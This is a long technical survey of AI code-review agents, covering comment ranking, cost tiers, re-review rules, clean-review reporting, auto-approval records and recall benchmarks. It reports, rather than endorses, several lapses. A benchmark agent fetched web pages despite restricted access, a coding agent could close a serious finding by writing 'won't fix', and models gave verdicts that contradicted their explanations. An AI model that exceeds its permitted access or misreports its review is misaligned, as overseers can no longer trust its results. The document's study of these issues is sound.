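The last step drops findings that are not worth the reader's time. A team can set the threshold for this by hand, but Atlassian trained a model, called the comment ranker, to score each proposed comment from 0 to 1 for how likely the author is to act on it. The reviewer posts only comments that score above a cutoff, which Atlassian chose through A/B tests on live pull requests.

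The ranker is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small open-source language model. Atlassian trained it on more than 53,000 comments that its AI reviewer had posted on the company's own pull requests. Each comment was labelled by whether the pull request's author later changed the commented line. The ranker's only input is the text of the comment, without the code or the description of the change.

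Atlassian credits the ranker with helping to raise the addressed rate, the share of comments after which the author changes the code, to 40–45% without reducing coverage much. The rate for human comments was about 45%. Atlassian gives no rate from before the ranker, so the size of the improvement is unclear. An early version was trained on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its repositories, the addressed rate fell from about 40% to 33%, then recovered after the company retrained the ranker on the larger collection. By contrast, switching the model that wrote the comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5 hardly affected the rate.

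The ranker's input doesn't include the code, so its score can't show whether a comment is true. "Checkout will crash on an expired code" gets the same score whether or not checkout crashes. The ranker can only learn which kinds of comment developers tend to act on, so it can't replace the testing step.

Such a filter will suppress useful comments of several kinds:

- **Comments about design.** These often need discussion or a larger change. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers resolved 36–43% of its comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but were less likely to resolve design comments in the same pull request.
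- **Comments whose fix belongs elsewhere.** The shop's diff does not include the checkout page, so the reviewer attaches its comment to the new `return None` line. The developer fixes the checkout page and leaves that line alone. The label then records the most useful comment on the pull request as a failure.
- **Warnings about rare, serious problems.** The training data contains few examples of them, and the label gives a prevented outage the same weight as a renamed variable.

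The label also produces false successes, because an author may change the line for an unrelated reason.

Developers reject some valid comments, so a team that counts every ignored comment as false will underestimate its reviewer's accuracy. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, counts this way for Cursor's reviewer. By the time of the merge, developers had resolved 52% of the bugs the reviewer reported at launch, and Zhao infers that the rest were false positives. In Lin and colleagues' data on CodeRabbit, however, 42% of the comments that developers rejected were valid. In 23.7% of rejections the developer had knowingly chosen the weaker solution, for example by leaving out error handling in a prototype, and in 18.3% the developer preferred another style. A filter can still reasonably remove many of these valid comments.

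Lin and colleagues also tried to predict rejections from the comments. Large models with a simple prompt reached an F1 score (precision and recall combined into one number) of up to 64%, and small models trained on past replies reached 76%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a filter that rejected every comment would get 72% if the test set had the same 56.3% rejection rate as the whole collection and the score treats rejections as the target.

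A learned filter can also become self-confirming. Once it blocks a type of comment, developers can't respond to those comments, so the next round of training has no new evidence about them. A team can avoid this by posting a small random sample of the comments the filter would have dropped.

### How much effort to spend

These steps take time and money, so products adjust them to the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that large or complex pull requests get more agents and a deeper read, while trivial ones get a light pass. Reviews average $15 to $25 and 20 minutes, but both figures vary with the change. The price also rises with the number of findings that need verification, so false findings make a review more expensive even if the author never sees them. The software news site InfoQ (2026) quotes AI researcher Nir Zabari's complaint that the announcement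 did not explain what each parallel agent focuses on or why the product is better than others.

At Anthropic, 84% of reviews on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines produced findings, averaging 7.5, compared with 31% and an average of 0.5 on those under 50 lines. The reviewer therefore reported more findings per line on small changes, with over one per 100 lines compared with less than 0.75 on the large ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may miss more in them despite using extra agents.

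Cloudflare's system is much cheaper, at an average of $1.19 per review and a median time of 3 minutes 39 seconds. It sorts merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, into three tiers:

| Tier | Size of the change | Agents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines and 20 files | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines and 20 files | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-sensitive file | 7 or more | $1.68 |

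The security exception matters because the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The shop should add its payments folder to the exceptions, since a small change there could otherwise get only the lightest review.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how an AI reviewer's inference budget, the limit on how much text it can generate while it works, affects how many problems it finds. They collected problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then ran GPT-5.1-Codex on the same changes with different budgets and counted how many of the known problems it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems. They argue that this is because writing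 a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas a reviewer can show that a change is wrong with a few targeted checks.

Recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on AI-written code as thinking time was reduced. A team that reduces thinking time may therefore lose the most recall on changes written by its coding agents. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the AI-written code, so it may have missed the kinds of mistake it tends to make. OpenAI suggests only that AI-written code may be harder to check.

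The test probably makes small budgets look better than they are. It includes only problems that an earlier model had found, so a reviewer gets no credit for using extra time to discover something new. OpenAI reports that larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms, but the test can't distinguish a false alarm from a new discovery without more human checking.

### Reviewing again after new commits

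A pull request often changes several times before it merges. Cloudflare reviews each one 2.7 times on average, at a total cost of about $3.25. The same number of reviews would cost $40 to $68 at Anthropic's prices, so Anthropic lets teams choose whether to run a review after every push, once when the pull request opens, or only on request. Cursor (2026) avoids some repeat reviews by skipping diffs that Bugbot already reviewed before the developer pushed them.

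A reviewer that starts afresh each time will repeat itself. Cloudflare's coordinator therefore receives its previous review and the status of every comment it posted, along with rules for each case:

| What happened to the earlier finding | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| The author fixed it | Leaves it out and closes the comment |
| The author did not fix it | Reports it again, which keeps the existing comment open |
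| Someone marked it as resolved | Accepts that, unless the problem has become materially worse |
| The author replied "won't fix" or "acknowledged" | Treats it as resolved |
| The author disagreed | Reads the reasons, then closes the comment or argues back |

The "won't fix" rule respects the author's decision, but it is risky when the author is a coding agent, which could close a serious finding just by writing "won't fix". A team could allow only people to dismiss critical findings.

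Closing fixed comments is hard because the reviewer has to determine whether the problem is gone. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity below one but accepts −3. The first new commit only reformats the code, which makes the comment "outdated" even though the problem remains. The second rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so a test of −3 passes although the problem is only partly fixed. The third fixes it completely by moving the check to a helper function. The fourth changes the helper so that it accepts zero again.

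Alenezi simulated such histories for 441 problems in small Python programs. A rule that treated a problem as fixed once the commented line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. A rule that stopped checking after the first successful test missed every problem that came back. Alenezi's own method keeps the tests for each problem and reruns them whenever the code they depend on changes. With tests written from the review comments alone, it wrongly marked 13% of remaining problems as fixed and caught 88.3% of those that returned. Across the experiments, it reached the same decisions as rerunning every test on every revision, with 34% fewer test runs. Because the histories are artificial, these figures show how each rule can fail but not how often it would in real projects.

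The shop's reviewer can test the fix with the script it already used to send an expired code through checkout. It should rerun the script after the developer's fix and close the comment if the customer sees a message instead of an error. It should run the script again if a later commit changes either page or `discount_rate`.

New comments on old code also annoy authors. Models vary from run to run, so a second review can raise something that the first one missed. If each run has a 30% chance of reporting a particular nit, three runs have a 66% chance of reporting it at least once. An author who has fixed everything in the first review may then get a new list, and another after that. For this reason, Anthropic suggests posting only important findings after the first review. A serious bug is still worth reporting late, but the comment should make clear that the code was already there in the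 first round, so that the author doesn't look for the cause in the latest fix.

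## What to say when the reviewer finds nothing wrong

GitHub reports that Copilot gives actionable feedback in 71% of its reviews and makes no comment in the other 29%. The company published those figures before it added an approval assessment to every review, so Copilot now leaves a short judgement even when it finds no problems. Other agents can still post nothing, leaving the author to guess which of several possible reasons explains the silence.

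### What silence can mean

Suppose the shop's developer opens a pull request, and an hour later the agent has posted nothing. What the developer can conclude depends on what happened:

| What happened | What the developer can conclude about the code |
|---|---|
| The agent never started, or its budget ran out | Nothing |
| The run crashed or timed out | Nothing |
| The agent skipped some files | Nothing about those files |
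| It found only problems below its threshold | A serious bug is less likely, but there are smaller problems |
| It found nothing | A bug is less likely |
| It judged the change safe to merge | A bug is less likely, and the agent saw no other reason to involve a person |

All of these can happen with current products. OpenAI's troubleshooting list for when Codex doesn't respond starts with checking that reviews are turned on for the repository. On GitHub, Codex posts only findings at its two highest priority levels, so it may have lesser findings that it doesn't post. According to GitHub, Copilot skips log files, SVG images and dependency files such as package.json, and it stops reviewing when whoever pays for the reviews reaches their budget. By default, it reviews each pull request only once, so silence after a new push may mean that it never read the new code.

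Sometimes the agent runs but does a weaker review. If GitHub Actions, the service that runs Copilot's tools, is unavailable, Copilot still produces a review but can't gather context from the whole project. An author can also change the review, by accident or on purpose, because Copilot reads its instructions from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them, but an author could also use it to switch off an inconvenient check.

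A clean run is evidence that a change has no serious bugs, though weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose 10% of changes have a serious bug, and the agent reports half of these bugs and raises no false alarms. Out of 100 changes, it reports nothing on 95, and 5 of those have a bug, so a clean run lowers the chance of a bug from 10% to about 5%. With a recall of 16%, in the middle of the range that *OpenCodeReview* reported for its own reviewer, the chance falls only to 8.5%. A crashed run provides no evidence, so the chance stays at 10%.

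It may even be higher, because reviews don't fail at random. Until August 2026, Copilot could not review pull requests of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines (GitHub, 2026), so it left out the changes that most needed a second look.

### Four ways to report a clean review

A team can let the agent post nothing, post a neutral status line, write an assessment, or approve the change and give its reasons. Each option supports a different conclusion:

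| Design | Example | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| No output | | Only that no comment has arrived |
| Neutral status line | "Reviewed commit 4f9c2e1. No findings of medium severity or above." | The agent finished its review of that version and found nothing above its threshold |
| Written assessment without approval | "Ready to approve. Both pages that call `discount_rate` handle expired codes." | The agent also judged the whole change, but somebody else still has to approve it |
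| Approval with reasons | The same text, attached to an approving review | The team's rules let the agent approve this change, and perhaps no other reviewer has read it |

According to Anthropic, when its Code Review finds nothing wrong, the check on the pull request shows that it detected no issues, and Claude may add a short confirmation comment. If the run fails, the check's title changes to "Code review encountered an error" or "Code review timed out". The check ends neutral either way, so the pull request's author has to read the title to tell a clean run from a failed one. A failed run doesn't retry on its own, and GitHub's "Re-run" button doesn't restart it, so someone has to request another review in a comment or, on some pull requests, push a new commit. When an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, Claude posts a comment explaining that it skipped the review.

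A diff can also look clean because GitHub failed to display some findings. If GitHub rejects a comment because its line has moved, the finding is still in the check's details. Teams that block merges based on the number of serious findings should have their script block the merge when it can't find a count, because treating a missing count as zero would let a crashed review pass as a clean one.

Kodus, which makes an AI reviewer called Kody, separates these cases more clearly. Kody's check shows whether the review completed, completed with warnings, failed or never ran, regardless of whether Kody found problems, and gives the reason for a skipped review. Kody also adds a different emoji to the pull request for a review in progress, a completed review, a skipped review, a missing licence and an error, but a team can turn off the ones for skipped reviews and missing licences. On Azure DevOps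 and Bitbucket, Kody posts the emoji for skipped and failed reviews as comments but has none for a completed review, so a clean review there can look as if it never happened.

A good status line doesn't overstate what the review established. According to GitHub, Visual Studio shows "Copilot did not comment on any files" after a clean Copilot review. This is less reassuring than "No bugs found", but it's true even if Copilot missed something.

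Copilot puts its approval assessment in an overview comment, which also shows how much effort the review used. The session log shows which tools it called. According to GitHub, a new push cancels Copilot's approval. An assessment without an approval may describe an older version of the code if Copilot hasn't reviewed the latest push.

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want to run their own reviewer, requires a verdict even when there are no findings. Codex has to choose between "patch is correct" and "patch is incorrect", explain its choice and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. The format has no "can't tell" option and no field for what Codex checked. The guide's GitHub script posts the verdict as a summary comment, but if the results file is missing, the posting steps skip the comment and finish without an error. The GitLab version stops with an error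 instead, which is safer.

An approval is the strongest of the four responses, and a team shouldn't issue one automatically just because the reviewer posted no comments. Kodus offers a setting that approves clean pull requests. A team that uses it should check whether findings below the posting threshold still prevent approval. If they don't, raising the threshold to reduce nitpicking would also make approvals easier to get.

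### Human reviewers often approve in silence

People also approve many changes without commenting. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. They also checked reviews by hand for superficial reviewing, which they call the "LGTM smell" after the phrase "looks good to me", and found it 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in the others.

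Most silent approvals could still have been careful. If 4% of commented reviews were superficial, for example, that ratio would put the figure for silent ones at 14%. Gön and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in how often people reopened the issues linked to the pull requests. A reopened issue can be a sign of a bad fix, but it's a crude measure, since people may report a new bug as a new issue. Still, the study gives little reason to think that requiring a comment would have prevented defects.

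It did find that pull requests with silent reviews tended to have significantly more late commits, which the author adds after the reviewer has approved. Reviewers may have commented less on work that needed only some tidying. Whatever the cause, the approval was for an earlier version of the code, and a later reader can only see this by comparing the approval with the commits.

Graphite, which sells code review tools, reports a similar count in *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*. Reviewers approved 46% of merged pull requests without comment, and another 19% had fewer than three words across all their reviews. In 8.4% of merged pull requests, several people approved and none commented.

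Developers disagree about whether approving without comment is a problem. *"LGTM" isn't automatically a bad code review comment* (2024), a blog post, argues that reviewers shouldn't write needless feedback to prove that they looked, because it wastes both their time and the author's. *On commenting and approving pull requests* takes the opposite view and describes commenting on almost every change, even if only to praise it, because comments show that someone has thought about the code. The first argument is stronger for an AI reviewer, because a model can produce a thoughtful-sounding remark about any diff in seconds, which makes the remark poor evidence of a careful review.

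The bigger problem is that different kinds of approval leave the same entry in the history. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss compares a reviewer who understood the change, one who opened 400 lines late in the afternoon and clicked approve, and a rule that merged the change with nobody looking. Voss accepts automatic merges as good practice for small routine updates, but wants the history to show permanently that they were automatic.

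### What happens when a model has to explain its verdict

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent judges code more carefully when it has to explain itself. The test used more than 700 short programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each of the more than 1,400 programs met its requirement, without running the code.

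They used three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. These are the results for HumanEval:

| Model | Correct code rejected: direct | With explanation | Full | Buggy code accepted: direct | With explanation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
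| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

In all three collections, every model rejected more correct programs with the full prompt than with the direct one. Most also accepted fewer buggy programs, so the full prompt made them stricter without making them better at telling good code from bad. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 451 correct programs with the full prompt, up from 184, and accepted almost no buggy ones, down from 19. It made about 14 extra wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance it avoided.

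Asking for a fix seems to matter more than asking for an explanation. Asking only for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, but it made Mistral more lenient in all three collections. Also asking for a fix then increased wrong rejections for every model except Llama. The full prompt asked for reasons only when a model rejected the code, which may have led the models to look for faults. We can't tell from the study what would happen if a model had to give evidence for each approval.

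The smaller differences may be noise. When Jin and Chen used the full prompt again in a later experiment, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 36.0%. Gemini rejected 25.0%, down from 34.1%, which was no worse than its result with the direct prompt.

Current reviewers should do much better than these rates suggest, because the models tested are old, some are small, and none could run the code. The figures in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* imply that its reviewers, given a similar prompt, wrongly rejected at most about 6% of correct functions. Some of the rejections Jin and Chen counted as wrong may also have been reasonable, because a short requirement can have more than one plausible reading.

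### When the explanation doesn't match the verdict

Jin and Chen also examined 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the reviewer made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could test. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement; in 13.2%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most"; and in 11.7%, it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

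Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the two. GPT-4o had rejected a program that its own explanation supported in 93% of its 61 contradictions. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it accepted a program while describing a defect in it, so anyone who read only the verdict would have missed the warning. A team could have a second model compare each approval with its explanation and send any mismatch to a person.

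When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the known symptom in 91–100% of cases, but the type of bug in only 38–75%. The bug-type measure may be too strict. In one example, a function for counting digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model pointed this out, and a programmer could have fixed the bug from its explanation, but the answer counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic rather than a wrong value.

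Running the code helped much more than asking the model for more text. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the model's proposed fix through the same tests. If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the rejection to an acceptance. It does the same if the original passes and the fixed version fails. Averaged across the models, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Wrong acceptances rose slightly in most cases.

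A real pull request would benefit less, because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a correct program passes by design. The shop's tests all passed even though checkout crashed on expired codes. A filter that relied on those tests would have overturned a correct rejection, unless one of its extra generated tests sent an expired code through checkout.

### Reasons that a reader can check

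An explanation can help a reader verify the verdict or merely make it sound convincing. "The change is well structured and handles expired codes gracefully" would suit the shop's original diff as well as the corrected one. A better reason names something that would have come out differently if the code were wrong:

| Reason that only persuades | Reason that a reader can check |
|---|---|
| "Expired codes are handled correctly." | "Sent the expired code SPRING20 through checkout. The page showed the message and no error." |
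| "No other code is affected." | "Searched for `discount_rate` and found two callers, the cart and checkout pages." |
| "Test coverage is good." | "Ran 41 checkout tests. All passed. None uses a reissued code." |
| "This is a low-risk change." | "18 lines in two files. No changes to payments, login or the database." |

The checkable versions are slightly longer, but a developer can repeat the search in seconds, and errors in them are easy to spot. If the shop's receipts page also called `discount_rate`, someone who knew the code would notice it was missing from the list of callers. A confidence score of 0.9 means little until the team has compared past scores with what happened to the changes.

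A review can narrow a reader's attention even when its reasons are good. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), human reviewers who received an automated review looked mainly at the parts of the code it pointed to. An agent should therefore give its reasons and also list what it did not examine.

### Keeping the review with the change

Ona, a company that sells tools for running coding agents, keeps its agent's reasons for every change. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes how the company first spent two weeks noting which pull requests its human reviewers had approved without adding anything. It then wrote six criteria for changes that the agent may approve. A change must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not touch any of the following:

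- protobuf files, which define the messages that programs exchange
- database migrations
- infrastructure or build configuration
- authentication or authorisation logic
- audit logging or monitoring.

Ona's agent reviews every pull request and posts a structured comment. The comment explains how the change meets each criterion if the agent approves it, or why a person needs to look if it doesn't. An engineer always merges the change, and Ona counts that merge as the approval event for SOC 2, an audit standard for how companies protect customer data. Ona keeps the agent's comment with the engineer's identity and the time of the merge. The head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or the agent's prompt, and Ona treats a new AI model as a material change to the policy.

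The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of pull requests merged in a four-week period rose from 1,316 to 4,149. Stark reports that weekly deployments tripled, but those figures are the merge counts divided by four, so they are not separate evidence. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, and Stark gives no figures for bugs or reverted changes. The case therefore shows that a team can keep written reasons for its approvals at this pace, but not that the approvals were right.

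Ona's criteria are mostly reasons why nobody else has to read a change, not reasons to think the code works. The shop's first discount diff, which contained the crash, would have met all six. The merging engineer's name isn't a reason to think the code works either. Stark describes engineers who merge as soon as the approval arrives, while they still remember the change, so the name will often be the author's.

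A more useful record would cover both questions. Here is one for a small change to the error messages on the shop's shipping address form:

> **The review agent approved commit 4f9c2e1. No human reviewed it.** The agent checked all three changed files and both pages that use the form. It ran 26 form tests, which all passed. It also submitted an empty postcode and one with a space, and both produced the intended message. It did not examine the mobile app or the translated messages. Under policy version 7, the agent may approve this change because it is Tier 1 (display text only), is 18 lines long, and includes no payment, login, database or build files.

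The commit number shows whether anyone changed the code after the approval, so it would have exposed the late commits that Gön and colleagues found. The first line meets Voss's demand that automatic decisions remain recognisable. If a customer later reports a broken message in the mobile app, the engineer on duty can see that the agent did not check the app. However, the list of unexamined areas can't be complete, because the agent would leave out any area it had failed to identify, such as reissued discount codes.

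Ordinary software should fill in as much of the record as possible. It can take the commit, line count, file paths and test results directly from the system, so they don't depend on the model's account of its own work. The model then needs to write only what it did and didn't check.

The record takes little time to read if it stays this short. At about 20 seconds each, reading one for all 4,149 of Ona's pull requests would take 23 hours, or roughly half an hour for each of its 43 contributors over four weeks. Posting a new record after every push would add to that time, so the agent should update the existing one. It should also write full records only for changes that it approves. When a person still has to approve the change, a status line with the commit number and a link to the details is usually enough.

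The record is most useful later, when an auditor asks who approved a change or an engineer is tracing a fault. Pull request comments are normally stored on the hosting site, not in the code's history. A team that may change hosting sites, or that has to keep evidence for years, should also save the records somewhere it controls.

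## Testing whether the reviewer finds real bugs

To measure a reviewer's recall, a team needs changes whose bugs it already knows. A benchmark supplies such changes, a list of the known problems in each (the ground truth), and a rule for deciding whether a finding matches one of them. Scores are hard to compare across benchmarks. In October 2026, the leading reviewer on one benchmark found 26% of the known problems, while the leader on another found 72%. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the benchmarks count as a known problem.

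### Choosing the ground truth

| Source of the known problems | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that people made on past pull requests | Raising what human reviewers raised, including matters of taste | Valid problems that nobody mentioned |
| Tests written from such comments | Comments that lead to a working fix | Problems that are hard to test, and good fixes that differ from the expected one |
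| Bugs traced back to the change that introduced them | Finding faults that somebody later had to fix | Bugs that nobody noticed or that are hard to trace |
| Bugs planted in working code | Finding the faults that the test's makers thought of | The subtler mistakes of real developers |
| Findings pooled from several sources and then confirmed | Finding a wide range of problems | Anything that none of the sources found |

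No person commented on the shop's discount change, so a benchmark built from human comments would list no problems in it and would mark a reviewer wrong for warning about reissued codes. A benchmark built from later bug fixes would count the same warning as a success.

Scoring a reviewer against human comments can understate its precision. If it posts ten comments, eight of them correct, but people raised only three of those eight, its measured precision is 30% instead of 80%. Recall can be overstated, because the list of known bugs omits those nobody found, which may be the hardest ones.

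Human comments also include nitpicks that pull request authors accepted just to be agreeable. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) avoids these nitpicks by using defects from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and their fixes. It measures how many defects a reviewer detects and how useful the reviewer's comments are.

Some older benchmarks compare the wording of comments, which is even worse. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Telegram bot library, where a person and Codex both warned that a function would crash on malformed input such as `[1]`. The two comments scored 0 out of 100 for similarity on BLEU-4, which is based on shared runs of up to four words, and only 55 on a measure that compares meaning.

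Testers who plant bugs know what is wrong and where. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, tested reviewers on 580 issues planted in 100 pull requests. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* points out that a language model inserted the issues, so they may not resemble the bugs that people write.

Another weakness of planted bugs in public programs is that models may have seen the answers in training. Harloff (2026), in *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers*, warns that popular practice targets such as OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop, have been public for years. Harloff, a co-founder of the security vendor Dam Secure, cites a private test in which recall was as low as 32.5%.

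### How CRBugBench traces bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, which is built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company. Half of the public tasks involve a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge, and half involve one that people found afterwards.

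For the first half, the researchers collected review discussions from merged pull requests and dropped comments by bots, by the pull request's author or on files without source code. They sampled 8,639 of the rest and had a language model remove those about style, naming, tests and other matters that weren't bugs. That left 865, or 10%.

For the second half, they started from pull requests that fixed a reported bug and used a method called SZZ to look for the pull request that introduced it. SZZ takes the lines that the fix deleted or modified and runs `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line. The pull request responsible for most of those lines is suspected of introducing the bug.

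At the shop, an engineer might fix the reissued-code bug by rewriting `if code in EXPIRED`. SZZ would trace that line to the discount pull request, which would then become a task. But if the checkout crash had also reached customers, an engineer would probably fix it on the checkout page, whose lines came from a much older pull request, and SZZ would identify the wrong change.

Tidying up code can cause similar errors, because whoever tidied a line becomes the last person to have changed it. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 check 1,168 links between fixes and the changes suspected of causing the bugs, and it rejected 432. They then removed poorly described bugs, which left 689. These filters make the ground truth more accurate, but they probably also remove many bugs that involve several files. Those bugs are harder for reviewers to catch, so recall on all real bugs may be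 lower than recall on the benchmark.

The researchers also checked 40 bugs from the finished pipeline by hand and judged that 37 were real defects a reviewer could have detected from the available context. If the rest are similar, a perfect reviewer would score about 92%.

In each task, the agent gets the change, its title and description, and the repository as it was at the time, with all later history deleted. Nobody tells the agent that there is a bug. The researchers restricted internet access and told agents not to cheat. Claude Opus 5 still fetched about 25 archived web pages during one task, but an AI-assisted audit of the runs found no cheating.

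### Language models as judges

The agent returns a list of findings, which it ranks by severity. Three models from different companies then compare each finding with the known bug, and the majority decides whether they match. Using three companies' models reduces the risk that a judge favours findings written by its own family. On 40 reviews that the researchers also judged by hand, people and models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

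The score is top-k recall, the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the agent's first k findings. For a team that would read only three comments per pull request, the relevant score is the one for k = 3, however many findings the agent lists.

These judges have an easy task because they are given the known bug to compare each finding with. Deciding whether a finding is true without a known bug is much harder. *CRJudgeBench* tests this by having agents use the repository to work out whether a review comment is trustworthy. A team can therefore let models match findings to known bugs after a small check by hand, but shouldn't rely on them alone to decide whether a finding that matches no known bug is false.

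### What the reviewers found

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the known bugs in the public tasks within its top five findings. It took 9.8 minutes and cost $2.97 per review on average. The table shows selected models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool:

| Model | Caught before merge | Found after merge | Average | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
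| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 | $1.22 |

The agent reported 64.2% of the bugs in this half of the benchmark, all of which human reviewers had missed in the original changes. This makes the 64.2% the most useful figure for a team that already has human reviewers. Luna is good value, with 78% of Opus 5's recall at 21% of the cost.

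Between February and July 2026, the best result rose from 47.7% (Opus 4.6) to 71.9% (Opus 5). Part of the rise comes from longer lists of findings. Opus 4.6 made only about two findings per review, so it rarely filled all five places. If only the first finding counts, the rise is much smaller, from 36% to 42%.

This benchmark measures recall and ignores noise, so a reviewer isn't penalized for listing more findings. Opus 5 made more than six findings per review, of which at most one could match a known bug. The others may be useful discoveries or false alarms, but the score would be the same either way. Every task also contains a bug, so a separate test is needed to measure how a reviewer treats clean changes.

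When the agents found the known bug, they ranked it among their top three findings 89% of the time, so a team could cut a long list to three comments and lose few of these bugs.

Recall was up to 25.5% lower on the private repositories (probably percentage points, which is how the paper states its other differences). Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. Yang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the drop to this difference and suggest that the private code also requires more specialist knowledge. The models' training data may also have included some of the public projects' later fixes. But newer models did better on the private tasks too, so memorizing those fixes can't explain all the progress.

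### Which bugs the reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues also estimated how features of the change and the bug affect the odds of finding it, with the other features held constant. An odds ratio below 1 means a bug is harder to find. The last column shows how each ratio would change a reviewer's 70% chance of finding a bug.

| Condition | Odds ratio | A 70% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Diff larger by one standard deviation | 0.591 | 58% |
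| Diff with a greater mix of changes, such as code, tests and settings | 0.795 | 65% |
| Change that fixes a bug, compared with a new feature | 0.521 | 55% |
| Usability bug, compared with a functional one | 0.454 | 51% |
| More severe bug | 1.906 | 82% |
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.621 | 86% |

The programming language and the size of the repository made no significant difference. The result for bug fixes is more surprising, because fixes are often small and have a clear purpose. The researchers suggest this is because agents focus more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. These are associations, so splitting a large change in two won't necessarily improve recall by the amount in the table.

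Across the six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 reported a problem in the file in 91.9% of runs and correctly diagnosed the bug in 75%. Better search alone would therefore help less than better judgement about what the code does.

One reason may be that agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Running code helped Opus 5 find some bugs that the others missed. In a project called GitExtensions, it installed the development tools and wrote a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the published program.

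Agents also trust the author too much. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both explained what it was supposed to do. In another, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A team can test for this by rerunning some tasks without the description, though the reviewer will then miss bugs it can recognise only if it knows what the author intended.

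### A better prompt or more agents

The default prompt tells the agent to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that encourages the agent to explore more and list everything it finds, ranked by severity. They also tried several ways of combining agents. The gains are in percentage points of recall within the top five:

| Change to the reviewer | Model | Gain | Cost compared with before |
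|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for more findings | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.10 times |
| The same prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.3 | 0.90 times |
| The same prompt | Claude Opus 5 | None | 1.07 times |
| Five separate reviews, combined by another agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 5.55 times |
| Three separate reviews, combined | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5 | 3.6 times |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | GPT-5.6 Sol and two others | 2.5 | 3.5 times |
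| One agent that hands out parts of the work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 | 3.6 times |

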